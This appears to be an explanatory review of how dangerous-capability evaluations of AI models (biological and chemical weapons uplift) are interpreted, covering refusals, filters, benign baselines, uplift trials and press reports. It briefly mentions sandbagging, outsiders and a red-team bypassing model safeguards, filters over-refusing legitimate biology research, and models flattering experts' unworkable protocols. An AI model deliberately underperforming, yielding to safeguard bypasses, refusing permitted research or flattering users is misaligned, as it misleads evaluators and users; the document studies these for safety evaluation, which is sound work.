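# Comparing AI performance on dangerous tasks with performance on ordinary expert work

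## What is being compared, and what a failed task can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside researchers run them too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to do. By that standard, an impressive skill is dangerous only if it helps someone overcome a real obstacle on a credible path to harm.

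Suppose an evaluator describes a failed laboratory experiment with a dangerous virus and asks a model what went wrong. If the reply does not contain the right diagnosis, the evaluator records a failure, whether the model was able to give the diagnosis but refused or was unable to produce it. If the model refused, the public is protected only as well as the refusal holds, and anyone who gets around it has a capable assistant. If the model was unable to produce the diagnosis, getting around its refusals would not help, though the next version might be able to.

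A natural next step is to give the same model harmless work and see whether it fails there too. Its performance on that work is a benign baseline. How much we can conclude from this baseline depends on what else might have caused the original failure and on how closely the harmless work resembles the dangerous task.

### Safeguards, helpful-only models and uplift

Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. To measure what a model can do without safeguards, an evaluator can test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Usually only the developer and the testers it chooses have access to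 one. Everyone else has to test the released product with its safeguards on, and for them, comparing the results with performance on harmless work is often the best available substitute.

Many evaluations test people who use a model rather than the model alone. The quantity of interest is then uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from having the model, compared with a control group that has, say, only the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

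U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked. In a small trial, one lucky success in the group using the model would trigger the same warning, so reports should give the raw counts alongside the ratio.

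Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that the research organisation RAND has applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute has tied it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI, when it has used the term at all, has meant changes from one version of a model to the next. Readers who see a claim that a model gives "no uplift" should therefore check whether it is based on tests with people.

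### Causes of a failure

When a model fails a dangerous task, evaluators tend to suspect a refusal first, and models differ widely in how often they refuse. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biological questions that a model for general users should or should not answer, found that the rate of compliance with the dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models. A high rate does not show that a model is competent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer applied the benchmark to a new model, cautions that the test does not assess whether the answers are scientifically correct or practically useful.

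Often a provider's filter blocks a request before the model can refuse it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) recorded filter blocks and model refusals separately when testing AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) on 107 biological tasks. On the legitimate research tasks in the set, the filter around GPT-5.5 blocked 40% of attempts and the model itself declined 4%. Anyone who counted only unanswered tasks would have attributed all of these failures to the model's caution, when almost all of them came from the filter.

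Some blocks leave even less trace because they return only an empty reply. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological material and found that as many as 78.6% of one model's conversational turns came back empty. An empty reply may come from a filter or from a technical fault. The usual scoring rules do not distinguish the two, and both *FUSE* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* count empty replies as refusals.

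Verbal refusals are hard to classify. Jin and colleagues used an automatic rule that scans the first 500 characters of a reply for stock refusal phrases, so a reply that opens with an apology and then answers the question still counts as a refusal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also counts a reply as a refusal if it offers only general background instead of the requested information. That rule is reasonable, but a model that could give only general background would produce the same reply. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals on grounds of harm from statements that the model cannot do what the user asks, and finds that one response can contain both. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) sorted replies to harmless requests and needed a category for compliant but unhelpful answers as well as categories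 for partial and full refusals.

A model can also fail because its developer removed the relevant knowledge, either by filtering dangerous material from the training data or by training the finished model to lose it. This removal is a safeguard, but in an evaluator's records it looks the same as ignorance, because the model answers willingly and gets the answer wrong. Using a helpful-only model does not solve this, since removing the habit of refusal does not restore the knowledge.

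The simplest explanation for a failed task is that the model tried, nothing stopped it, and it lacked the skill. Before accepting this explanation, evaluators have to rule out weak elicitation. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. CSIS stresses that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A model that fails with a one-line prompt and no search tool may pass with a better prompt and a few hours of computation. A low score therefore reflects both the model's ability and the evaluator's effort, and it is hard to know from outside how much each contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a model can deliberately underperform during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

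When people attempt a task with a model's help, a failure may lie with the user. A model can give a sound answer that a beginner misreads, distrusts or cannot physically carry out. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for at least three conditions in every uplift study: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If the model does well alone but people using it do badly, the problem lies in how they used it. Without the model-alone condition, researchers cannot tell whether the failure came from the model or from its use.

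Finally, the grader can be wrong. Jin and colleagues had a language model and three human experts score how usable the harmful answers were. The automatic grader ranked the models in a broadly similar order to the experts but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, so it would have counted some failures as passes. A grader can also record a harmful act as a failure. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on websites and checked automatically whether each task had ended in the expected state. That check might miss an agent that posted a variant of a harmful message on a different site.

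### Three kinds of harmless comparison

The harmless work in a benign baseline can stand at very different distances from the harmful work.

The closest comparison is with a matched benign task, a harmless version of a harmful task with the same steps, tools and difficulty. Tur and colleagues built 250 such pairs. In one pair, the harmful task has the agent blackmail a shop's owner through the site's contact form, and the harmless version has it use the same form to thank him for a discount. The site and the actions stay the same, and only the purpose and wording of the message change. If the match is good, a difference in performance suggests that the safeguards caused it.

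A proxy task requires the same skill as a dangerous task but uses different steps. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked people with no laboratory experience to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce a human protein. They reasoned that the procedure resembles ones a malicious actor might need, without putting participants in excessive danger. Both kinds of task require careful bench work: growing cells, keeping samples usable and noticing when a step has failed. The organism and the goal differ, and any safety filter would probably react differently too. Evaluators accept these differences because the alternative is to have volunteers practise the dangerous task itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological tasks for AI agents, makes this trade-off by design, measuring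 skills that could serve harm while minimising the spread of hazardous information.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose trusting a proxy only after performance on it has predicted performance on similar tasks. To measure similarity, they would describe tasks along several dimensions and compute how close any two are. Their suggested minimum for the prediction is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. This threshold is low, and researchers can check the prediction only on safe tasks, so they must still assume that it holds for the dangerous one.

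The most distant comparison is with ordinary expert tasks, which are professional or skilled work with no link to the harmful domain, such as a doctor consulting a model about a difficult diagnosis. The model and the general need for expert judgement under real conditions stay the same, but the steps, tools and subject all change. This comparison can hardly isolate the effect of a safeguard, but it bears on the broader question of whether the model helps people with hard practical work at all.

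### Four outcomes and their first readings

With one harmful and one harmless task, each passed or failed, there are four possible results. Each result suggests an interpretation, but could also be explained in other ways.

| Harmful task | Harmless task | First reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model has the skill and the safeguards did not stop it | A lenient grader; a harmful task too easy to matter |
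| Fail | Pass | The safeguards worked | A harder harmful task; missing knowledge; chance |
| Fail | Fail | The model lacks the skill | Weak elicitation; safeguards that also block harmless work |
| Pass | Fail | Something is wrong with the comparison | A filter that reacts to alarming words; a badly matched pair |

A model that passes a harmless task and fails its harmful counterpart has not necessarily refused, though people take this result more readily than any other as proof that safeguards work. *SafeArena* (Tur et al.), which tested models released in 2024, reports a "normalized safety score": among the pairs whose harmless version the agent completed, the share in which it did not complete the harmful version. The paper treats a high score as a sign that the agent refuses harmful tasks effectively. Yet Qwen-2-VL-72B scored 21.5% while refusing only 0.7% of harmful tasks, so refusal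 can explain almost none of its failures in those pairs. Most must come from differences in difficulty within the pairs or from variation between runs, even though researchers designed the pairs to match and checked them by hand. The share that refusal doesn't explain would probably be larger if the harmful task were compared with a proxy task or an ordinary expert task.

An AI can pass a harmful task and fail a harmless one because current filters are sometimes more likely to block the harmless one. Wintermute and colleagues found that nearly every combination of model and agent software they tested refused legitimate research tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard. The legitimate tasks came from published biology and were full of words such as "pathogen". The wording of the hazardous tasks seemed harmless because the danger lay in an attached data file. The main results measure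 refusals, not the quality of the work, so they do not show that any agent completed a hazardous task well.

### Refusal and skill in one formula

Refusal and skill combine in a simple way:

observed success = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when the model answers.

Refusals here include requests that a filter blocks. Suppose that a model succeeds on 20% of harmful tasks and 60% of harmless ones. It might be capable of 60% of the harmful tasks too but refuse two thirds of them, which leaves 20%. It might instead never refuse and succeed only 20% of the time, or refuse half the requests and succeed on 40% of the rest. Nobody can tell which is true from the two scores alone, yet the first model would be a serious danger without its safeguards, while the second would give mediocre help with harmful tasks with or without them.

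The harmless score is used to estimate the missing term, which is the model's success rate on the harmful tasks it answers. If the harmful tasks are no harder than the harmless ones, and the safeguards didn't affect the harmless ones, that success rate is 60% and the refusal rate has to be two thirds. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, if an oversensitive filter had blocked a quarter of the harmless tasks, the model would have succeeded on 80% of those it answered, and by the same reasoning it must have refused three quarters of the harmful ones. A log of refusals helps because it gives the refusal rate directly and limits what the success rate could be.

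Tur and colleagues published enough detail to try this on real agents. Human raters judged how two of them had handled harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 6.2% of the tasks and Qwen-2-VL-72B completed 22.2%, a gap of more than three to one. But Claude had refused about 64% of the tasks and Qwen under 1%. Dividing completions by the tasks that each agent did not refuse gives about 17% for Claude and 22% for Qwen. Most of the apparent difference in ability disappears. (Even this does not reveal how Claude would have done on the tasks it refused, which may have been easier or harder than the others.)

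Jin and colleagues use the same product, but with a measure of severity in place of the pass rate. Their expected harm is (1 − RR) × H, where RR is the share of harmful queries that end without a compliant answer and H is the average score, out of 100, for how usable the compliant answers are. They insist on reporting RR and H together. A model may refuse most queries and still give usable answers to the few it accepts, so a high refusal rate can hide a danger. H alone doesn't show how often the model refuses, because it covers only compliant answers. They also calculate a second version that counts only explicit refusals and treats empty replies as if the model had answered with its average severity. When the two versions differ widely, much of the measured safety comes from empty replies.

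Tests of agents have also adopted this approach. AgentHarm is a benchmark whose tasks come in harmful and harmless variants. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a refusal rate and a score over the runs without refusal for each variant. Success rates alone would give two numbers instead of four, and the example above lacked the additional two.

Refusal rates are no better without a measure of skill. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), an audit of 32 models, found that a model's ability to generate valid biological sequences strongly predicted how often it produced plausible harmful ones (rank correlation 0.82). Refusal rates could not distinguish models that differed in this ability. A developer could therefore release a more capable model with the same refusal rate, and an evaluator who tracked only refusals would miss the increase in capability.

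### The 2025 call for a baseline

All these comparisons are relative, setting harmful work against harmless work or a model with safeguards against one without. In 2025 a forum post, *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, complained that a more basic measurement was missing. It said developers had graded how much sensitive information models give out, but not how far an amateur could get with it. The post was prompted by a dispute over Claude Opus 4. Its developer, Anthropic, had warned that the model could help people make weapons and had described its safeguards. Outsiders soon claimed to have bypassed them and obtained useful information about a chemical weapon. The post argued that nobody could judge this claim without the missing measurement.

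The proposed remedy was an experiment in which people with little or no training in chemistry or biology, perhaps computer science graduates, would receive equipment, a budget and a model. They would attempt a harmless task, such as growing glowing bacteria or synthesising ibuprofen, and researchers would measure their success as the models improved and the tasks got harder. Evaluators could then compare an alarming conversation with transcripts of conversations that had, or had not, led a beginner to a finished product. The post conceded that safety rules would probably make such a study impossible at a university.

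A commenter replied that Anthropic had already done exactly this for biology but, by its own admission, not for chemistry. According to the commenter, the company's report described people with biology degrees but no specialised weapons knowledge working on practical tasks related to biological weapons with a helpful-only model, while a comparison group had no AI assistance.

"Exactly" is too strong, because the commenter describes trained biologists and weapons-related tasks, while the post asked for untrained people and harmless products. It is also unclear what "practical" meant. Romero-Severson and colleagues observe that uplift studies in biology had generally tested whether a model helps people develop attack scenarios or laboratory protocols, and that there is a large gap between describing such work and doing it, especially for people without expertise. Their pilot at Los Alamos National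 Laboratory had ten beginners work at a real bench, which was closer to what the post had asked for.

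## The view that failures on harmful tasks show safeguards at work

Some researchers and developers take a model's failure on a harmful task mainly as a sign that its safeguards held. They accept that failures have other causes too. But they think that a model that already does demanding scientific work could probably have done the harmful work, and that anyone who finds a version with weaker safeguards will get the help the evaluator did not get.

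### The argument from shared steps

Much of the work in a dangerous biological project is ordinary biology. Someone trying to make a weapon and someone trying to make a vaccine both have to search the literature, plan experiments, order materials and find out why a culture died. In 2026, Anthropic stopped several scientists from using its model Claude for research that might have served a weapons project. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) reports that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the kind of research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. If Anthropic could not tell the scientists' purpose, the steps they asked about must have suited either one.

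Models also do many of these steps well. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Suppose a model helps a student rescue a failing cell culture but declines once the student mentions a weapon. Only the stated purpose has changed. That can trigger the model's safeguards but does not affect what the model knows about cell cultures, so the safeguards are the best explanation of the failure.

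The forum post *opus made a biodevice w me* draws this inference from personal experience. The writer, who had very little background, designed a biotechnology device with a model's help and concluded that models were probably already close to being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon. "I just didn't want to build a weapon," the writer wrote. However, one person's success with a device is weak evidence about pathogens.

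The post was responding to *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that a lack of expertise still keeps most people from making a biological weapon. "I am concerned that a genius in everyone's pocket could remove that barrier," he writes, referring to systems more powerful than those of the time. He thinks stopping determined users from getting such help will probably take additional layers of defence beyond ordinary training. Futurism quotes a stronger claim from a 2025 RAND report, that models from 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development" by guiding laypeople.

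The argument is weaker for whole projects than for single steps. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged evaluators to study the entire chain of developing and deploying a harmful agent, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, and not just the model's knowledge of biology. Errors also accumulate across steps. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. A claim about a whole weapons project therefore has to rest on a comparison with a harmless project of similar length, not with a set of separate laboratory questions.

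### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A developer can check the argument directly by giving the same dangerous task to a model with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers report both results. It calls the version without safeguards the pre-mitigation model and the released version the post-mitigation model. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so if no earlier version without safeguards exists, they have to build a helpful-only model for the test.

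Bowen and colleagues describe what a developer should do for each combination of capability and refusal. They consider a model that has no dangerous capabilities and refuses reliably to be probably safe even to publish for anyone to download. A model that has no dangerous capabilities but complies with dangerous requests may be safe for now, but the developer should strengthen the safeguards before building anything more capable. A model with dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably could run as an online service if the developer protects its files from theft. If a model has dangerous capabilities and complies, it needs better safeguards before any release.

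Few developers reported both results in early 2025. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for its o1 model, with figures and methods. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta publicly described its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails" although they still refused requests, so readers could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill.

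The proposal also asks developers to test how well their safeguards withstand attack. Where details are too sensitive to publish, developers would at least say whether a model had crossed a stated threshold and give the full results to a government institute. The institute would also get access to the pre-mitigation model. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers already called for comparing risk with and without safeguards.

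Bowen and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate is useful even when the model cannot do the harmful task, because it gives early information about safeguards that a more capable successor will need. They are replying to a possible objection from developers that refusals hardly matter once one convincing result shows the model cannot do the task. They also acknowledge that a helpful-only model creates a risk because it could be stolen.

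Some later work, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), has tested both the hazardous biological knowledge of models and their tendency to refuse. System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, have become long, and Amodei writes that Anthropic's often run to hundreds of pages. OpenAI has also warned that its ChatGPT Agent could potentially help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). A long system card or a warning meets the proposal only if it gives results for the same model with its safeguards on and off.

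### A case study of four models

Bowen and colleagues tested their approach on four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Far stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are out of date.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they needed questions that would reveal dangerous knowledge but that the public versions would still answer. They used the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has about 400 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could contribute to harm, worded mildly enough not to trigger a refusal. The models refused almost none of them. The researchers therefore treated accuracy on WMDP as a lower bound on what each model could do without safeguards. That is reasonable for knowledge, but picking an answer from a list is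 very different from helping someone at a laboratory bench.

To measure compliance, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests of the kind a malicious user might make. They ran the requests through a safety classifier, Llama Guard, and kept the 39 it labelled unsafe. They then used an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, to assess whether each model had complied.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and describes both as arbitrary and purely illustrative.

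| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Capable and compliant; needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Capable but refuses; suitable for a controlled online service |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Less capable and refuses; may be safe even with open access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Less capable and refuses; may be safe even with open access |

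The classifications depend heavily on the thresholds. Bowen and colleagues point out that if 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models might be fit for release, and GPT-4o's high compliance would mainly be a warning about its successors. The small number of requests is less of a problem. Each request accounts for about 2.6 percentage points, so the three cautious models complied with roughly four to six requests each and GPT-4o with about twenty. Chance could easily change the order of the cautious three, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between them and GPT-4o.

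The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is the best evidence here that failures reflect safeguards. The two models did about equally well on the chemistry questions, but o1 complied with far fewer dangerous requests, so the difference can't be due to ignorance of chemistry.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, also from FAR.AI, multiplies the two scores, as in the earlier formula for observed success:

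effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

On the case-study figures, this comes to about 35–38% for GPT-4o and 7–11% for o1. If neither model had safeguards and both complied with every request, both would score 70–75%. The safety gap, the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards, would then be more than 60 points for o1 and under 40 for GPT-4o. In tests on Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download, the safety gap grew with model size.

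Under this measure, a model that knows no chemistry can score higher than o1 with its safeguards on. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would be right about 25% of the time. If it also complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would be 25%, more than twice o1's figure.

### Press reports of chatbot answers in 2026

Newspapers gave the view its most vivid support. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, 2026) drew on more than a dozen conversations, shared by experts, in which chatbots, including public ones, gave detailed answers about biological weapons. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested an unreleased model for an AI company and said it helped plan an attack and included points he hadn't thought to ask about. The company then added safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. Another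 scientist asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words. He found errors in the response but thought it could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

In two other conversations in the article, a chatbot's refusal did not mean that an answer was unavailable. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT about dropping substances from a great height. It declined to model the spread of biological material because the information would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a city. When Times reporters asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops, it refused, but an older version that was still available discussed the microbe in detail. Anthropic said that it offers older versions deliberately, because they are less likely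 to provide harmful information.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI said most of the requests were about poisons. They apparently came from real users, not testers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some users received step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff not to let the models refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT знає, як створити біологічну зброю?*, the company replied that it designs its systems to reject harmful requests and evaluates the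 safety of every new version.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the Times that the conversations it had seen lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. Google said its biologists had judged the Gemini conversations harmless and the information in them publicly available, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Of these points, only Sanderford's casts doubt on the model's skill, because plausible text may be wrong or incomplete. Public information may be correct and still add little, because the user could have found it elsewhere.

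The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The experts based these judgements on reading the transcripts, and the article describes no attempt to carry out the instructions. Futurism's retelling calls the instructions Relman received "viable", which goes further than the Times did.

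### Willing answers and correct answers

The main objection to this view is that a model may agree to help with a harmful task and then get it wrong. If a model usually fails when it agrees to help, its refusals prevent very little harm.

Bowen and colleagues report some of the evidence against this view in an appendix, where they compare five Llama 3 models with helpful-only versions of the same models. The helpful-only versions refused far fewer of the 39 open-ended chemistry requests and did about as well as before on the multiple-choice questions. If refusals had been the main obstacle, correct open-ended answers should have become much more common. They became more common in one model, stayed level in another and became rarer in the other three. For Llama 3.1 70B, the refusal rate dropped from 46% to 8% while open-ended accuracy stayed at 15%. If the model had answered the open-ended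 requests it didn't refuse as accurately as the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 64%, its open-ended accuracy should have risen from about 35% to about 59%.

Bowen and colleagues doubt the measurement because the automatic grader makes mistakes and some of the results are inconsistent. One model, for instance, appears to have refused 84% of the requests and answered 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. They have more confidence in the multiple-choice scores as a measure of dangerous capability. They may be right, but without a trustworthy score for open-ended answers, the case study shows only that o1 refused requests that GPT-4o answered, not that o1's answers would have been any good.

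Their more general reply is to treat every capability score as a lower bound, since elicitation may have been weak, and to leave a safety margin. In a passage quoted in *opus made a biodevice w me*, Amodei replies that he is less worried about fixed knowledge than about a model that can take an average person and "walk them through a complex process that might otherwise go wrong", as technical support might with a computer problem. The user reports what happened and the model tries again, so one wrong answer need not end the project. A test that scores single answers would not measure this kind of help.

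Trials with people are needed to show whether beginners can recover from a model's errors in this way. The Times mentions research, including a study supported by AI companies, in which chatbots helped novices learn certain laboratory skills but were not particularly helpful for the range of complex tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. Amodei's reply is more convincing for trained users, who can often spot a wrong step and correct it themselves. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, told the Times that making a virus was about as feasible for an amateur as reassembling a Swiss watch, but that he worried about experienced people using AI.

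## The view that failures show models are not yet useful for hard practical work

Sceptics argue that if a beginner using a model fails at an ordinary laboratory task that triggers no filters or refusals, safeguards can't be the reason. A weapons project needs similar bench skills, and usually more of them, so the beginner would probably fail at that too, whether or not the model refused to help.

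The inference holds only if the same cause of failure applies to both tasks. Sceptics usually point to tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by doing or watching.

### What instructions leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that finding instructions is not the hard part of building a biological weapon. Scientists published protocols for most of the relevant techniques decades ago, and language models have only made them easier to find. But protocols leave a lot out. One may include an instruction to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, the liquid, the instrument and how long the tube has been standing. Experienced researchers judge this by feel. They also know the faults of their own equipment, such as an incubator that runs slightly hot.

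People acquire this feel by failing repeatedly alongside someone who can explain what went wrong. A beginner whose culture has died often can't tell which of many small errors killed it, but a mentor may have seen the same thing before. Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people also learn through apprenticeship, and nobody would let someone who had only read the textbooks operate on a patient. If skill comes from supervised practice, a model that produces more text doesn't relieve the shortage of skill, because text was already plentiful.

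The historical evidence comes mainly from state weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that a Soviet institute sent extensive protocols and samples to the factories meant to produce its anthrax and smallpox weapons. The factory staff could not produce either weapon until the original designers came to help. At one plant in Kazakhstan, anthrax production took five years. After the designers had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, adapting the process to local conditions took three of those years. She adds that some know-how belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, so no single expert could pass all of it on.

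The people in the Soviet cases were professionals with state backing, which makes their difficulties striking. But they were trying to produce weapons in factories, a much larger job than a small group would attempt. The cases are also better evidence about documents than about interactive help, because a model, unlike a written protocol, can answer questions.

Olvera's own example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, is closer in scale. The cult had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet it harmed no one when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop. A reader who had worked with DNA replied below the essay that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that most laboratory work needs only ordinary coordination and some basic training.

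### Advice that beginners cannot judge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without some knowledge of the field cannot tell whether a model's suggestions are right. This is her reply to the idea that a model might replace the mentor because it can answer follow-up questions and suggest what went wrong. A May 2026 Hindustan Times feature, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, credits her with the point that people who need a model's help won't know when the help is bad, which it calls "the fundamental paradox of uplift."

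Others have reached the same conclusion from experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 beginners that found no significant overall benefit from the models, and warns that beginners may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute part of that result to wrong advice rather than poor manual skill. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its models helped even people with doctorates write better protocols for complex virology experiments, but that every protocol still contained an error that would have ruined the experiment. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged them and elaborated on it.

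Amodei's comparison with technical support applies when a mistake is quickly visible, because a beginner needs no expertise to see that nothing grew overnight and tell the model. The paradox matters more when an error stays hidden for several steps or the beginner cannot test the result.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided the ten beginners in their Los Alamos pilot, all laboratory employees, into two groups of five. One group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, while the other had the internet without AI.

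Everyone received the same equipment and materials, including the DNA to insert into *E. coli* bacteria. They had to produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin, and a measuring instrument checked the finished samples for it. The work took about three days, and participants who failed could try once more.

| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the first day at the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
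| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Instrument confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but only three of its members made the final product, against two in the internet group. If the model had made no difference, chance would still have put at least three of the five confirmed successes in the ChatGPT group half the time. The wider gap at the first attempt, three against one, would arise by chance about 26% of the time. Once two people in the internet group had made the product, the study was too small to show much. Even if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded, a split that favourable would arise by chance about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

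The success rates also do not show what beginners could have done alone, because an expert offered help to participants in either group who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They describe the results as consistent with uplift but not proof of it, and they recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a task people can manage without AI leaves little room for a model to help.

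The pilot is inconclusive, but it also poses a problem for the sceptics. Two people with no laboratory background made a specific protein within two attempts, without AI. They had expert help, but their success is still hard to reconcile with the idea that all bench work takes years of apprenticeship.

The observations are more informative than the counts. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A sceptic could have taken this as a clear example of what text can't teach about equipment. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 in its "deep research" mode, though users then complained that long answers slowed them down.

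### RAND's 2024 attack-planning study

Some of the earliest evidence for the sceptical view came from studies of planning, without laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, describes an exercise with models available in summer 2023. Twelve teams of three played attackers in four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

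Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score into one:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

Multiplying the two scores lowers the viability of a plan that is strong on one and weak on the other. Scores of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3.0, while 5 and 1 give 2.2, although the sum is the same. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64). The experts did not rate any plan as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could have detected a difference of about one point, so they could have missed a modest benefit or handicap.

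The participants used models with safeguards, so the result may not mean that the models lacked skill. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines, which Mouton and colleagues think probably explains why those teams scored about the same as the teams with no chatbot. The other chatbot was more willing to answer, but its users lost time getting round its safeguards and checking its answers. The study did not include a model without safeguards, so it can't show whether inability or refusal caused the result. Sceptics who cite it as evidence of inability are making the same mistake as people who attribute every failure to safeguards.

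Partway through, the researchers added a team skilled at getting past safeguards, which received the highest score of all, 5.24. Only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Chat logs and interviews suggested that the team succeeded by carefully reading academic papers, not by using the chatbot, so its score does not clearly support the safeguards explanation. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot.

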